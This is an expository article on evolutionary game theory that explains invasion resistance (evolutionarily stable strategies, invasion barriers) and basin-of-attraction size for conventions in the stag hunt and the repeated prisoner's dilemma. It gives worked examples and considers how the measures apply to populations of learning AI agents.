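# Invasion resistance and basin size as measures of stability for cooperative conventions among learning agents

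## What is a convention, and how can a population of learning agents be modelled?

A convention is a way of behaving that benefits each member of a group as long as enough of the others follow it. Driving on the right is the usual example. Nobody gains by keeping left while everyone else keeps right, but traffic would flow just as well if everyone kept left. Money, language and many habits of cooperation work the same way. Software agents that learn from experience can also develop conventions when they interact often enough that the best behaviour for each depends on what the others do.

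A group can usually settle on more than one convention, and some conventions leave everybody worse off than others would. Evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviour spreads through a population, has two common measures of a convention's stability. Resistance to invasion is the ability of a settled population to drive out a few agents who behave differently. Basin size is the fraction of possible starting points from which the population ends up at the convention. Calculating either requires a description of what the agents gain from each other's behaviour and a rule for how they change their own.

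### Games, payoffs and equilibria

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how well a player does, in money, points or training reward. A game with two players and a few strategies can be written as a table.

The stag hunt comes from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters who all keep to their posts will catch a deer, but any one of them can leave to chase a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, reduced the story to two hunters and gave it these payoffs:

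| Own choice | Other hunts Stag | Other hunts Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

Each row is a player's own choice, each column is the other player's choice, and each entry is what the row player earns. The game is symmetric, so each cell needs only one number. Hunting stag earns 4 if the other player also hunts stag and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare earns 3 either way.

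A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The stag hunt has two equilibria in which each hunter makes a definite choice. A hunter who switches alone drops from 4 to 3 if both were hunting stag, and from 3 to 0 if both were hunting hare. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but hunting stag is risky because it depends on what the other player does. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from hunting stag but is certain of 3 from hunting hare, so, as Skyrms points out, a cautious player hunts hare.

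Both of these equilibria are also strict, which means that a player who deviates alone does worse, not just no better. In a population whose members all choose from the same list, a strategy is a strict equilibrium if it does better against itself than any other strategy does against it. This difference matters in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), where two players earn 2 each if both choose the first of two strategies, and 1 each in every other case. A population that uses only the second strategy is at a Nash equilibrium, because a lone deviator still earns 1. But the deviator loses nothing, and when two deviators meet they earn 2, more than anyone around them, so their strategy can spread until it replaces the old one.

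Some philosophers would not call every such equilibrium a convention. David Lewis, whose 1969 book *Convention* is the starting point for most later work, set further conditions, which are listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). Among them, everyone must expect the others to conform and prefer that they do, another regularity must have been possible in its place, and all this must be common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). Seumas Miller has argued that hunting hare could never be a convention under Lewis's conditions, since a hare hunter has no reason to care what the others hunt.

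Agents that copy whatever performs well need not have expectations about one another, so a definition in terms of payoffs suits them better. All-Hare does count as a convention on that definition, because hunting hare has a higher payoff than hunting stag whenever more than a quarter of the others hunt hare. The economist Robert Sugden took a similar approach, treating conventions as evolutionarily stable strategies, roughly those that can resist any sufficiently rare deviant. His account also includes conventions of reciprocity, which Lewis's definition excludes and which require a second game to model.

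### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation is an equilibrium in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns the reward R, and if both defect, each earns the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Many treatments also require R to exceed the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns to exploit each other.

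Matters change when the same two players meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a fixed probability δ, the continuation probability, that they play another. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), and a strategy is now a rule for choosing each move in the light of the earlier ones. Five such rules, all of them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, recur throughout the literature:

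- **Always defect**: defect in every round.
- **Always cooperate**: cooperate in every round.
- **Tit for tat**: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's previous move.
- **Grim** (also called trigger): cooperate until the other player has defected once, then defect for the rest of the game.
- **Win-stay lose-shift** (also called Pavlov): start by cooperating, repeat the last move if it earned R or T, and change it if it earned P or S. This comes to the same thing as cooperating whenever both players made the same move in the round before.

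Skyrms works out the effect of repetition when T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1 and δ = 0.6, and the only strategies are grim and always defect. The game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Two grim players cooperate throughout and earn 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each. A defector who meets a grim player earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the expected 1.5 further rounds, for a total of 7. The grim player in that match earns 1 + 3 = 4. Two defectors earn 2 × 2.5 = 5 each.

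| Own strategy | Other plays grim | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 7.5 | 4 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

This game is a stag hunt, because grim is the best reply to grim, always defect is the best reply to always defect, and two grim players get higher payoffs than two players who always defect. (Skyrms counts any game with this tension as a stag hunt, even if the safe choice's payoff varies somewhat with the opponent's choice.) In general, grim is a better reply to grim than always defect is when the continuation probability δ is greater than (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half here.

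Grim is strict when its only rival is always defect, but not once always cooperate is also available. If nobody makes a mistake, any two players who use always cooperate, tit for tat, grim or win-stay lose-shift will cooperate in every round, so an unconditional cooperator among grim players earns 7.5, the same as the grim players do. With no difference in payoff, nothing removes the unconditional cooperators, even though they are the easiest for a defector to exploit.

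The four cooperative rules respond differently to mistakes. If one of two grim players defects by accident, cooperation between them ends for good. After the same mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating for each other's last defection. Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the round after the mistake, both get a poor payoff, and both return to cooperation. But a win-stay lose-shift player who defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator earns T and keeps defecting. In the simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), win-stay lose-shift had an advantage over tit-for-tat because it repairs errors and exploits unconditional cooperators.

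Tit for tat became famous by winning both computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the data and found that its success depended on the design of the tournament, the criterion for winning and the particular payoffs. How well a strategy does depends partly on the other strategies in the population, so a model of the population has to track how the mix of strategies changes.

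### The replicator equation

A population state is the list of shares of the population that use each strategy. In the stag hunt one number describes it: x, the share that hunts stag. If agents meet at random in a large population, a stag hunter finds a partner with probability x and so earns 4x on average, while a hare hunter earns 3. The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978 for biological populations, turns these payoffs into a rate of change:

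dx/dt = x × (1 − x) × (4x − 3)

The left side is the speed at which the share of stag hunters grows. The right side includes x because agents can only copy a strategy already in use, and they come across it more often when it has more users. The factor 1 − x is the share of agents who hunt hare and could still switch. The last factor is the average payoff of Stag minus that of Hare, and its sign alone determines whether the share of stag hunters rises or falls. With any number of strategies, each one's share grows at a rate equal to that share times the strategy's payoff advantage over the population average. With two strategies, this reduces to the form above because Stag's advantage over the average is 1 − x times its advantage over Hare.

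If 80% of a population hunt stag, stag hunters average 3.2, so the payoff difference is 0.2 and the share of stag hunters grows at a rate of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. Over 0.1 time units, the share rises by about 0.0032, to 80.3%. This changes the payoff difference and the rate for the next step, and the population continues towards everyone hunting stag. If the population starts at 70%, stag hunters average 2.8, the rate is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.042, and the share shrinks towards zero. The turning point is exactly 75%, where both strategies earn 3. A population can in principle stay there, but the slightest disturbance sends it one way or the other.

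### Why copying leads to this equation

Taylor and Jonker meant their equation to describe reproduction, where animals that do well leave more offspring, who behave as their parents did. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives an elementary proof that the same equation also describes agents who copy one another. In the model, every agent plays one game against a random opponent. Then one randomly chosen agent compares its payoff with that of another randomly chosen agent. If the second earned more, the first adopts its strategy with a probability equal to the payoff gap divided by the largest gap possible. Otherwise, the first keeps its own strategy.

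In the stag hunt the largest payoff gap is 3, between a lone stag hunter and a hare hunter. Suppose again that 80% hunt stag. A hare hunter who looks at a stag hunter sees a payoff of 4 with probability 0.8, and then switches with probability 1/3. A stag hunter who looks at a hare hunter has earned nothing with probability 0.2, and then switches for certain. Each kind of encounter makes up x(1 − x) = 0.16 of all comparisons. The net movement towards Stag is therefore 0.16 × (0.8/3 − 0.2), or about 0.0107 per comparison. This is the 0.032 of the replicator equation divided by 3, a constant that affects only the speed. In a population of a thousand, after each agent has had an average of one chance to revise, there will be about eleven more stag hunters, with some random variation. As the population grows, this variation averages out and the equation becomes exact.

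Several other imitation rules have the same average effect. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (Hadikhanloo et al., 2024) derives the equation from a pairwise comparison rule that goes back to Dirk Helbing, and *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) adds imitation driven by dissatisfaction and imitation of success.

It does matter, though, that the chance of copying is proportional to the gap. Fontanari shows that a nonlinear response to the gap leads to a different equation, and in the stag hunt the effect can be large. If agents copy anyone who did better, however small the margin, which is the rule that *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* examines, a hare hunter switches whenever the stag hunter it looks at found a partner (probability x), and a stag hunter switches whenever its own hunt failed (probability 1 − x). Stag hunting then spreads from any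 state above one half. At 60% it spreads even though stag hunters average only 2.4 against the hare hunters' 3. The turning point has moved from three quarters to one half with the same payoff table, so any prediction of where a population will end up depends on how its members are assumed to learn.

Critics such as H. Peyton Young have doubted that the replicator equation fits human beings, who act on beliefs and plans and do not simply copy whoever is doing well. That seems a fair worry about people, but it has less force for AI agents, which can be copied literally. An operator who runs many agents can replace the weaker ones with duplicates of the stronger, and a developer can adopt the instructions or training method behind a competitor's success. Copying then spreads what performs well, much as in the equation. Retraining, which adjusts an existing agent on new data or rewards, also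 pushes behaviour towards what has scored well. But both processes also introduce new behaviour. A copied agent may receive new instructions or extra training for another task, and a retrained one may start to act differently in situations the new training did not cover. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* combines selection and variation by design. Its agents learn the repeated prisoner's dilemma through reinforcement, that is, from the rewards their moves bring, and through a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better candidates and alters them at random, whereas the changes made by retraining need not be random.

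The replicator equation describes only how strategies already in use spread. It multiplies a strategy's share of the population by its payoff advantage, so a strategy that nobody uses stays at zero. A population of unconditional cooperators would therefore never change, however well a defector might do in it. New strategies have to be added separately as mutants, which are agents whose strategy differs from the established one for any reason.

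### Two questions about a convention

Whether an established convention lasts depends on what happens to mutants once they appear. In the stag hunt, both conventions survive a few mutants. A few hare hunters among stag hunters earn 3 while the stag hunters earn nearly 4, so copying removes the hare hunters. A few stag hunters among hare hunters fare even worse.

Whether a population arrives at the convention depends on where it starts. Under the replicator equation, a population in which half the agents hunt stag ends with all of them hunting hare, even though all-Stag would last if the population reached it. Skyrms asks how the same dynamics could take a population from hunting hare to hunting stag, and replies that "the answer is that you can't!"

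## When can a convention resist invasion?

In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to biology and gave a formal test for resistance to invasion. A strategy is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, when nearly everyone uses it, it earns more than any sufficiently rare mutant.

### The two conditions

Write u(X, Y) for the payoff to strategy X against strategy Y, E for the established strategy and M for a mutant. E is an ESS if two conditions hold for every possible M:

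1. u(E, E) ≥ u(M, E). No mutant does better against the established strategy than the established strategy does against itself.
2. If u(E, E) = u(M, E), then u(E, M) > u(M, M). When a mutant ties in the first comparison, the established strategy must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.

Both conditions come from comparing average payoffs. Suppose a share ε of the population uses M, everyone else uses E, and agents meet at random. Then E earns more than M by

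(1 − ε) × [u(E, E) − u(M, E)] + ε × [u(E, M) − u(M, M)]

When ε is very small, almost every encounter is with an agent who uses E, so the first bracket determines the sign unless it is zero. If it is zero, the rare encounters with mutants determine the sign, and condition 2 requires E to earn more than M in them. The two conditions are therefore equivalent to a single statement, which Huttegger and Zollman also give in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*: for every mutant M, there is a threshold above zero such that E earns more than M whenever the mutant's share is below it.

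Every strict equilibrium is an ESS, because strictness makes the first bracket positive for every mutant. But an ESS need not be a strict equilibrium. Suppose a game has two strategies, and everyone earns 1 except that two users of the first strategy earn 0 when they meet. In a population that uses the second strategy, a lone deviator still earns 1, so the equilibrium is not strict. But deviators earn 0 when they meet each other, while a user of the second strategy who meets a deviator earns 1, so the second strategy is an ESS.

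An ESS is also locally stable under the replicator dynamics, which means that a population that starts close enough to everyone using E returns to that state. If there is only one kind of mutant, E earns more, so its share grows until the mutants are gone. If there are several kinds, one can treat them as a single mutant that picks among their strategies at random, in the proportions in which they occur. The definition of an ESS covers such mixed strategies, and in a game with finitely many strategies one threshold works for all of them. E therefore earns more than the mutants do on average, hence more than the population average, and its share rises. For strict equilibria, the result also holds under what Huttegger and Zollman (2010), in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, describe as monotone selection dynamics, in which a strategy that earns more always grows at a faster rate.

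### The invasion barrier

The threshold in the definition is called the invasion barrier, and it is the largest share of a given mutant that the established strategy can still drive out. In the stag hunt, Stag earns more than Hare above the turning point of 75% stag hunters and less below it. So all-Stag repels an invasion if fewer than 25% of players switch to Hare, and all-Hare repels one if fewer than 75% switch to Stag.

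Both are ESSs, so the yes-or-no test does not distinguish them, although hare hunting withstands an invasion three times as large as stag hunting does. The difference comes from how much a lone mutant loses. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters loses 1 (getting 3 instead of 4), while a lone stag hunter among hare hunters loses 3 (getting 0 instead of 3). In a game with two strict equilibria, the barrier of each is the loss to a lone mutant playing against it divided by the sum of the two losses, which gives 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4 for stag hunting and 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4 for hare hunting. For grim against always defect, with the payoffs used earlier and a continuation probability of 0.6, a lone defector among grim players loses 0.5 and a lone grim player among defectors loses 1. Grim can therefore repel any share of defectors below one third.

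These figures assume that agents respond to average payoffs. If agents instead copy anyone who did better, the turning point moves to one half, so all-Stag repels any invasion by fewer than 50% Hare players. Both conventions are locally stable under either rule, so whether a convention can resist a small invasion depends less on the rule than how large an invasion it can resist.

### Why the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no ESS

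Grim and always defect are both evolutionarily stable strategies (ESSs) in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if they are the only strategies available. But no strategy is an ESS when agents can use any rule and never make mistakes.

Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out the reason in 1984. A strategy in a repeated game includes instructions for situations that may never arise. Two players who both use E produce one particular sequence of moves. A mutant that differs from E only in what it prescribes after some other sequence makes exactly the same moves as E, both against E and against itself, so all four payoffs in the two conditions are equal. Condition 2 fails because it requires a strict advantage. The mutant is neutral, meaning that it earns exactly what the established strategy earns while that strategy prevails. *Evolutionary Equilibria* (Bendor and Swistak, 1998) gives an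 example from Selten and Hammerstein in which the established strategy is tit for tat and the mutant is tit for two tats, which defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row. Everyone cooperates in every round, so nothing removes the mutant.

Always defect has the same problem. Suspicious tit for tat defects in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against players who always defect, it has no cooperation to copy, so it defects in every round and earns the same payoff they do.

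Imitation easily produces such mutants. Bendor and Swistak observe that an imitator sees only moves, and that infinitely many rules fit the same moves. A newcomer to a population of tit-for-tat players sees only cooperation and may well conclude that the rule is to always cooperate.

A tie might seem harmless, since a neutral mutant gains nothing by itself. But a third strategy can turn the tie into an advantage. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, concluded that no pure strategy, meaning one that does not randomise, can be evolutionarily stable. Bendor and Swistak (2001), in *The Evolution of Norms*, retell their example, in which both tit for two tats and suspicious tit for tat invade a population of tit-for-tat players. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1 and a continuation probability of 0.6, the expected payoffs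 over a whole match are:

| Own strategy | Against tit for tat | Against tit for two tats | Against suspicious tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.31 |
| Tit for two tats | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 7.19 | 8.5 | 5 |

The difference in average payoff between tit for tat and tit for two tats comes from the last column. Tit for tat answers the suspicious player's opening defection, and the two then take turns retaliating. Tit for two tats does not retaliate, so both players cooperate from the second round on. If 90% of the population use tit for tat and 5% use each of the others, tit for two tats averages 7.40, tit for tat 7.39 and suspicious tit for tat 7.14. Players who punish the suspicious strategy keep it down but lower their own payoffs, and those who do not punish benefit without that loss.

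The damage this does depends on how agents learn. If everyone adopts the strategy that did best in the previous generation, as Bendor and Swistak assume, the whole population switches to tit for two tats. Under the replicator dynamics with the same starting shares, the suspicious strategy dies out. Tit for two tats rises only from 5% to about 5.5%, and tit for tat makes up the rest.

Uncooperative populations can be invaded in the same way. Against tit for two tats, suspicious tit for tat earns 8.5 and always defect earns 8.2. In a population of defectors, a few players using tit for two tats are therefore enough to give suspicious tit for tat a higher average payoff than always defect.

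### A weaker concept and a ranking

One reply to the missing ESS is to ask for less. A strategy is neutrally stable if it does at least as well as any sufficiently rare mutant, so ties are allowed. This replaces the "greater than" in condition 2 with "greater than or equal to". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* sets several definitions side by side. They all share condition 1 and differ in what they ask of the established strategy when a mutant ties:

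| Definition | Requirement when a mutant ties |
|---|---|
| Axelrod | None |
| Bendor and Swistak | Do at least as well against the mutant as the mutant does against itself |
| Maynard Smith | Do strictly better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | Do at least as well as the mutant against every third strategy |

If a strategy counts as stable even when a mutant can do equally well against it, too many strategies qualify. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the game has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies, both cooperative and uncooperative. A neutral mutant can also spread by chance until a strategy that could not have invaded before is able to, which is called an indirect invasion.

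Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak ranked strategies by the smallest share of the population each needs to be stable, which they called its minimal stabilising frequency. A strategy that needs 60% can withstand any invasion of less than 40%, whatever strategies the invaders use, so a lower figure means a more robust convention. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (1997), they proved that under a standard evolutionary dynamic, retaliatory strategies of conditional cooperation need the smallest share. Less efficient strategies, whose users earn less with each other, need a larger share, and pure defection is the least robust.

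In their later paper, Bendor and Swistak required a strategy to be stable under every rule that makes better-earning strategies grow faster, including the rule that everyone copies the highest-earning strategy. If future rounds matter enough, no pure strategy that depends only on a player's own dealings with a partner can meet this standard, because mutants such as tit for two tats can always avoid the losses that come from punishing. The strategies that do meet it also respond to how the partner treats others. One of them, which the paper calls conformity, starts by treating everyone as a friend. A player remains a friend by cooperating with all friends and defecting against all foes, and anyone who breaks this rule becomes a foe permanently. Conformity players would punish tit for two tats as soon as it failed to punish a suspicious player's defection.

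With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and very long matches, conformity is stable from a share of two thirds. This can be worked out from the worst possible mix of invaders. Conformity players average 3 a round with each other and at least 1 with invaders, against whom they defect. An invader averages at most 1 against them, but could earn as much as 5 a round by exploiting some other kind of invader. If p is the share of conformity players, they earn at least as much as any invader when

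3p + 1(1 − p) ≥ 1p + 5(1 − p)

which gives p ≥ 2/3. The same calculation shows why inefficient conventions need more support. If the rule were to cooperate with friends only in every second round, friends would average 2 with each other, and the required share would be four fifths. If the rule were never to cooperate, friends would average 1, and no share below 100% would be enough.

The share of invaders that conformity can repel depends heavily on the strategies they use. If all the invaders defect in every round and matches last ten rounds on average, conformity can repel any share below 94%. The guaranteed threshold is only one third because in a mixed invasion some invaders can exploit others.

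The ranking gives cooperative conventions an advantage, but each agent has to know how its partners have behaved towards everybody else. The unforgiving version of conformity also works poorly if agents sometimes misperceive what others did. Bendor and Swistak describe the cooperative equilibrium as the easiest to reach. It is easier to reach than less efficient conventions, though two thirds is still a large share for a strategy that starts out rare.

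### Adding mistakes

The other main reply keeps Maynard Smith and Price's test but changes the game. The ties arise because some situations never occur, so a strategy's instructions for them don't affect its payoff. If players occasionally make the wrong move by accident, every situation eventually occurs, and those instructions do affect the payoff. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that a pure strategy can then be an ESS, provided it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

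Ordinary tit for tat does not meet this requirement. After a mistake, two tit for tat players take turns retaliating. With the payoffs in the table above, the player whose turn it is to retaliate earns 7.19 by doing so, but would earn 7.5 by cooperating and ending the cycle. Boyd found that a modified version of tit for tat does meet the requirement. Always defect also meets it, because defecting is the best reply to a player who will keep defecting whatever has happened so far.

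*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* reaches a similar mixture of results by assuming that nobody can be perfectly reliable. After any history, the probability of cooperating must lie between a small number e and 1 − e. When e is small enough, exactly three strategies that remember only the previous round are ESSs: noisy versions of win-stay lose-shift, always defect, and Grudge, which usually cooperates after both players cooperated and usually defects otherwise.

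Of the three, only win-stay lose-shift reliably maintains cooperation. When two Grudge players each make errors 1% of the time, their mutual cooperation has about a 2% chance of breaking down each round. They return to it only when both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which happens once in ten thousand rounds. So in a very long match, they would cooperate with each other only about 0.5% of the time.

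*Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* finds that mistakes make some conditionally cooperative strategies locally stable, but only if the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high relative to its cost.

The outcome also depends on the assumption that mistakes break the ties. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, instead assumed that players prefer higher payoffs and, when payoffs are equal, simpler strategies. Always defect is then the only ESS. An unconditional cooperator ties with a grim player but has a simpler rule, because it needs no instructions for dealing with defectors. It therefore replaces grim, and defectors then replace it. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether errors are common enough that those instructions get used, or so rare that the burden of maintaining them outweighs their benefit.

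### Large invasions and the path to a convention

An ESS must have a barrier above zero, but the barrier can be extremely small. If hunting stag together paid 3.003 instead of 4, all-Stag would still be a strict equilibrium and hence an ESS. Its barrier would be just under 0.1%, so a single hare hunter in a population of a thousand would earn more than the stag hunters. The definition also assumes a population so large that chance averages out. In a finite population, a rare strategy can sometimes take over by luck, and *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* derives separate stability conditions for that case.

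Showing that a convention is an ESS also does not explain how a population came to adopt it. Maynard Smith cautioned that when a game has more than one ESS, one has to study change as well as constancy. Huttegger and Zollman argue that biologists have often neglected this, and they give the example of a signaling game. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a message, a receiver acts on the message, and both gain if the action suits the state. Every ESS of this game involves perfect communication. When there are three or more possible states, however, the game also has equilibria in which the sender uses the same message for two of them. These are not ESSs, because some mutants do as well as the existing population, but the replicator dynamics need not carry a population from them to an ESS, so perfect communication may not evolve.

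## How large is a convention's basin of attraction, and what does the size depend on?

A convention's basin of attraction is the set of population states from which the dynamics lead to it, and its basin size is the fraction of all population states in that set. In the stag hunt under the replicator dynamics, populations with more than 75% stag hunters end with everyone hunting stag, and those with fewer than 75% end with everyone hunting hare. If every share of stag hunters from 0 to 100% counts equally, Stag's basin size is 25% and Hare's is 75%.

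Physicists who study systems with several stable states call basin size "basin stability". *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability that a system returns to a given stable state after a random disturbance, which need not be small. Basin size can therefore be read as the chance that a population starting at random arrives at the convention, or as the chance that a population already there returns after a random shock. Calculating either one requires an assumption about how likely each state is.

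### Estimating the size from simulations

With two strategies, one can find the basin by solving for the turning point. With many strategies there is seldom a formula, and the usual method is simulation. Schultz and colleagues set out four steps:

1. Draw N starting states independently, using the chosen weighting.
2. Run the dynamics from each one until it is clear where the system is heading.
3. Count the number M of runs that end at the convention.
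4. Take M/N as the estimate of the basin size.

Each run either ends at the convention or does not, so the estimate has the same sampling error as an opinion poll with a yes-or-no question. If the true basin size is S, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/N). For Stag's 25%, that gives:

| Number of runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 |

About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, so 1,000 runs will usually give a figure between 22% and 28%. The formula does not include the number of strategies, so a game with fifty strategies needs no more runs than a game with two, although each run may take longer to settle.

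Small basins need more runs to measure. If a convention's basin covers 0.1% of the states, 1,000 runs have a 37% chance of missing it. The estimated size is then zero, and the formula gives a standard error of zero too, which wrongly implies certainty. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016), which used 200 runs for each node of its simulated networks, avoided this with the Agresti–Coull method. A common version of that method adds two successes and two failures to the count. If none of 200 runs reaches a convention, the estimate becomes 2/204, or about 1%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

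Rounding errors can also send a run to the wrong convention if it passes close to the edge of a basin. Schultz and colleagues tested this effect on a driven pendulum whose basins have fractal boundaries, which remain intricate however far one zooms in. Changing the numerical precision altered where some individual runs ended, but most of the estimated basin sizes stayed within one standard error. The method failed for a system whose basins are so intermingled that every region containing part of one also contains parts of the others, with estimates varying by up to 50% depending on the precision. They advise repeating the estimate at a lower precision and checking that it changes by less than the sampling error.

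### Two strategies, one number

Stag's basin size and invasion barrier are both 25%. With two strategies, the population states form a line from all-Hare to all-Stag, and one turning point divides it. Stag's basin is the part of the line between the turning point and the all-Stag end. When Hare players invade an all-Stag population, they move it along this line toward the turning point, so the invasion barrier equals the length of the basin.

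A convention's barrier equals its basin size in any game with two strategies that are both strict equilibria, as long as agents belong to a single population and all states count equally. Both are given by the loss to a lone mutant divided by the sum of the two losses. For grim against always defect, with the payoffs used earlier (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1) and continuation probability δ, a lone defector loses (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) and a lone grim player loses 1. Grim's basin size is therefore 2 − 1/δ when δ is above 1/2. This is 33% at δ = 0.6, 50% at δ = 2/3, and 89% at δ = 0.9.

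Basin size in a symmetric two-strategy game is closely related to risk dominance, a concept John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988. A convention is risk dominant if following it is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. Its strategy therefore earns more when half the population uses it, so its basin covers more than half the line. In the stag hunt, Hare is risk dominant, but Stag is payoff dominant because everyone earns more at all-Stag than at all-Hare. In the repeated game above, grim is risk dominant once δ exceeds two thirds, which is when matches last more than three rounds on average.

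Harsanyi and Selten described how perfectly rational players might choose between equilibria. Risk dominance also has a meaning for agents that do no such reasoning, because it is connected with basins, but it does not always determine the size of the larger basin. In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) studied two agents who each adjust their own probability of hunting stag according to the replicator equation. In their version of the game, two stag hunters earn 5 each, a lone stag hunter earns 0, and a hare hunter earns 4 against a stag hunter and 2 against another hare hunter. In a single population, the turning point would be two thirds, and Stag's basin size would be one third. With two separate learners, a state is a pair of probabilities, or a point in a square. Panageas and Piliouras proved that the pair ends up hunting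 stag from exactly (18 − 2√3π)/27 of the square, or about 26.4%.

The boundary between the basins is now a curve. If one agent starts by hunting stag 90% of the time, the other only has to start above about 35% for both to end up hunting stag. If both start at 65%, both end up hunting hare. Hare still has the larger basin, as risk dominance implies, but the location of the mixed equilibrium no longer gives the basin sizes directly.

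### Which starting states count?

All these figures treat every state as equally likely. Panageas and Piliouras chose this uniform weighting to avoid assuming anything about the agents' initial beliefs, and they note that their techniques work with other weightings. But a uniform weighting is also an assumption, and it can be a strange one for a large population. Suppose each of 20 new agents tosses a coin to choose between Stag and Hare. More than 75% of them will choose Stag only 0.6% of the time, and with a thousand agents this will practically never happen. But if a tenth of a population of stag hunters occasionally switches to Hare, the population always remains in Stag's basin. With the same payoffs and turning point, Stag's basin size can be almost zero, 25% or 100%, depending on how likely each starting state is.

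With more than two strategies, basin size under the uniform weighting also depends on how the modeller lists the strategies, even if the agents' behaviour stays the same. Suppose the list for the stag hunt contains two versions of Hare that differ only in name. A population state now consists of three shares. If all such states are equally likely, Stag's share exceeds 75% in one sixteenth of them, so its basin size drops from 25% to 6.25%. If the list instead contains Stag twice, the two versions have a combined basin size of 43.75%.

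This problem is serious in repeated games because infinitely many strategies cooperate with one another in every round. The share of states that lead to cooperation therefore depends partly on how many of these strategies, and how many uncooperative ones, the modeller includes.

One remedy is to choose starting states that suit the question. *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016) describes drawing them from a narrower set that a system can reach in practice. Its own method also draws uncertain features of the system at random, which would be useful when nobody knows the exact payoffs. Suppose hunting stag together gives each player a payoff of R instead of 4, and R is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 5. The turning point is 3/R, and Stag's basin size averages 23% over the possible values of R.

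The set of starting states should include some larger departures from the convention. If nearly all the starting states are very close to it, any locally stable convention has a basin size close to 100%, and the measure adds nothing to the test for an ESS. For a game with two strategies, it is simpler to report the turning point, which does not depend on how the starting states are weighted.

### How the learning rule changes the basins

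The turning point depends on how agents learn. If they copy any agent that did better than they did, instead of responding to average payoffs, Stag's basin doubles to 50% of the states.

In a symmetric game with two strategies, the choice among learning rules that respond to average payoffs does not affect the basins of attraction. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, compare the replicator dynamics with the best-response dynamics, in which a small fraction of agents is always switching to whichever strategy earns the most against the current population. The basins are identical under both rules, even though best-response learners need to know the payoffs and what everyone is doing, while imitators only need to see how well others have done. With two strategies, the one that earns more grows under either rule, so the population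 moves in the same direction and only the speed differs.

This result assumes that best-response learners can see the whole population. Suppose instead that each agent in the stag hunt sees only three others, chosen at random, and picks the best reply to those three. Hunting hare is the best reply if even one of them hunts hare, since one third is more than the required quarter. The agent therefore hunts stag only if all three do, which has probability x³ when a share x of the population hunts stag. Since x³ is less than x for any x strictly between 0 and 1, the share of stag hunters falls from every mixed state. All-Stag is still a strict equilibrium, but its basin is a single point. With samples of ten, an agent hunts stag if it sees at least eight stag hunters, and the basin size is about 13%. It approaches 25% as samples grow.

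William Sandholm proved a general version of this in 2001, which *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) summarises. Suppose agents sample k others, with k at least 2, and one strategy is the strict best reply whenever at least 1/k of the opponents use it. From any fixed positive starting share, the probability that this strategy takes over approaches one as the population grows. *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection* (Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux, 2015) lets the sample size vary at random and gives conditions under which a single equilibrium attracts almost all starting states. When agents have limited information, a risk-dominant convention can thus attract nearly all starting states, even if its rival would have a sizeable basin under full information.

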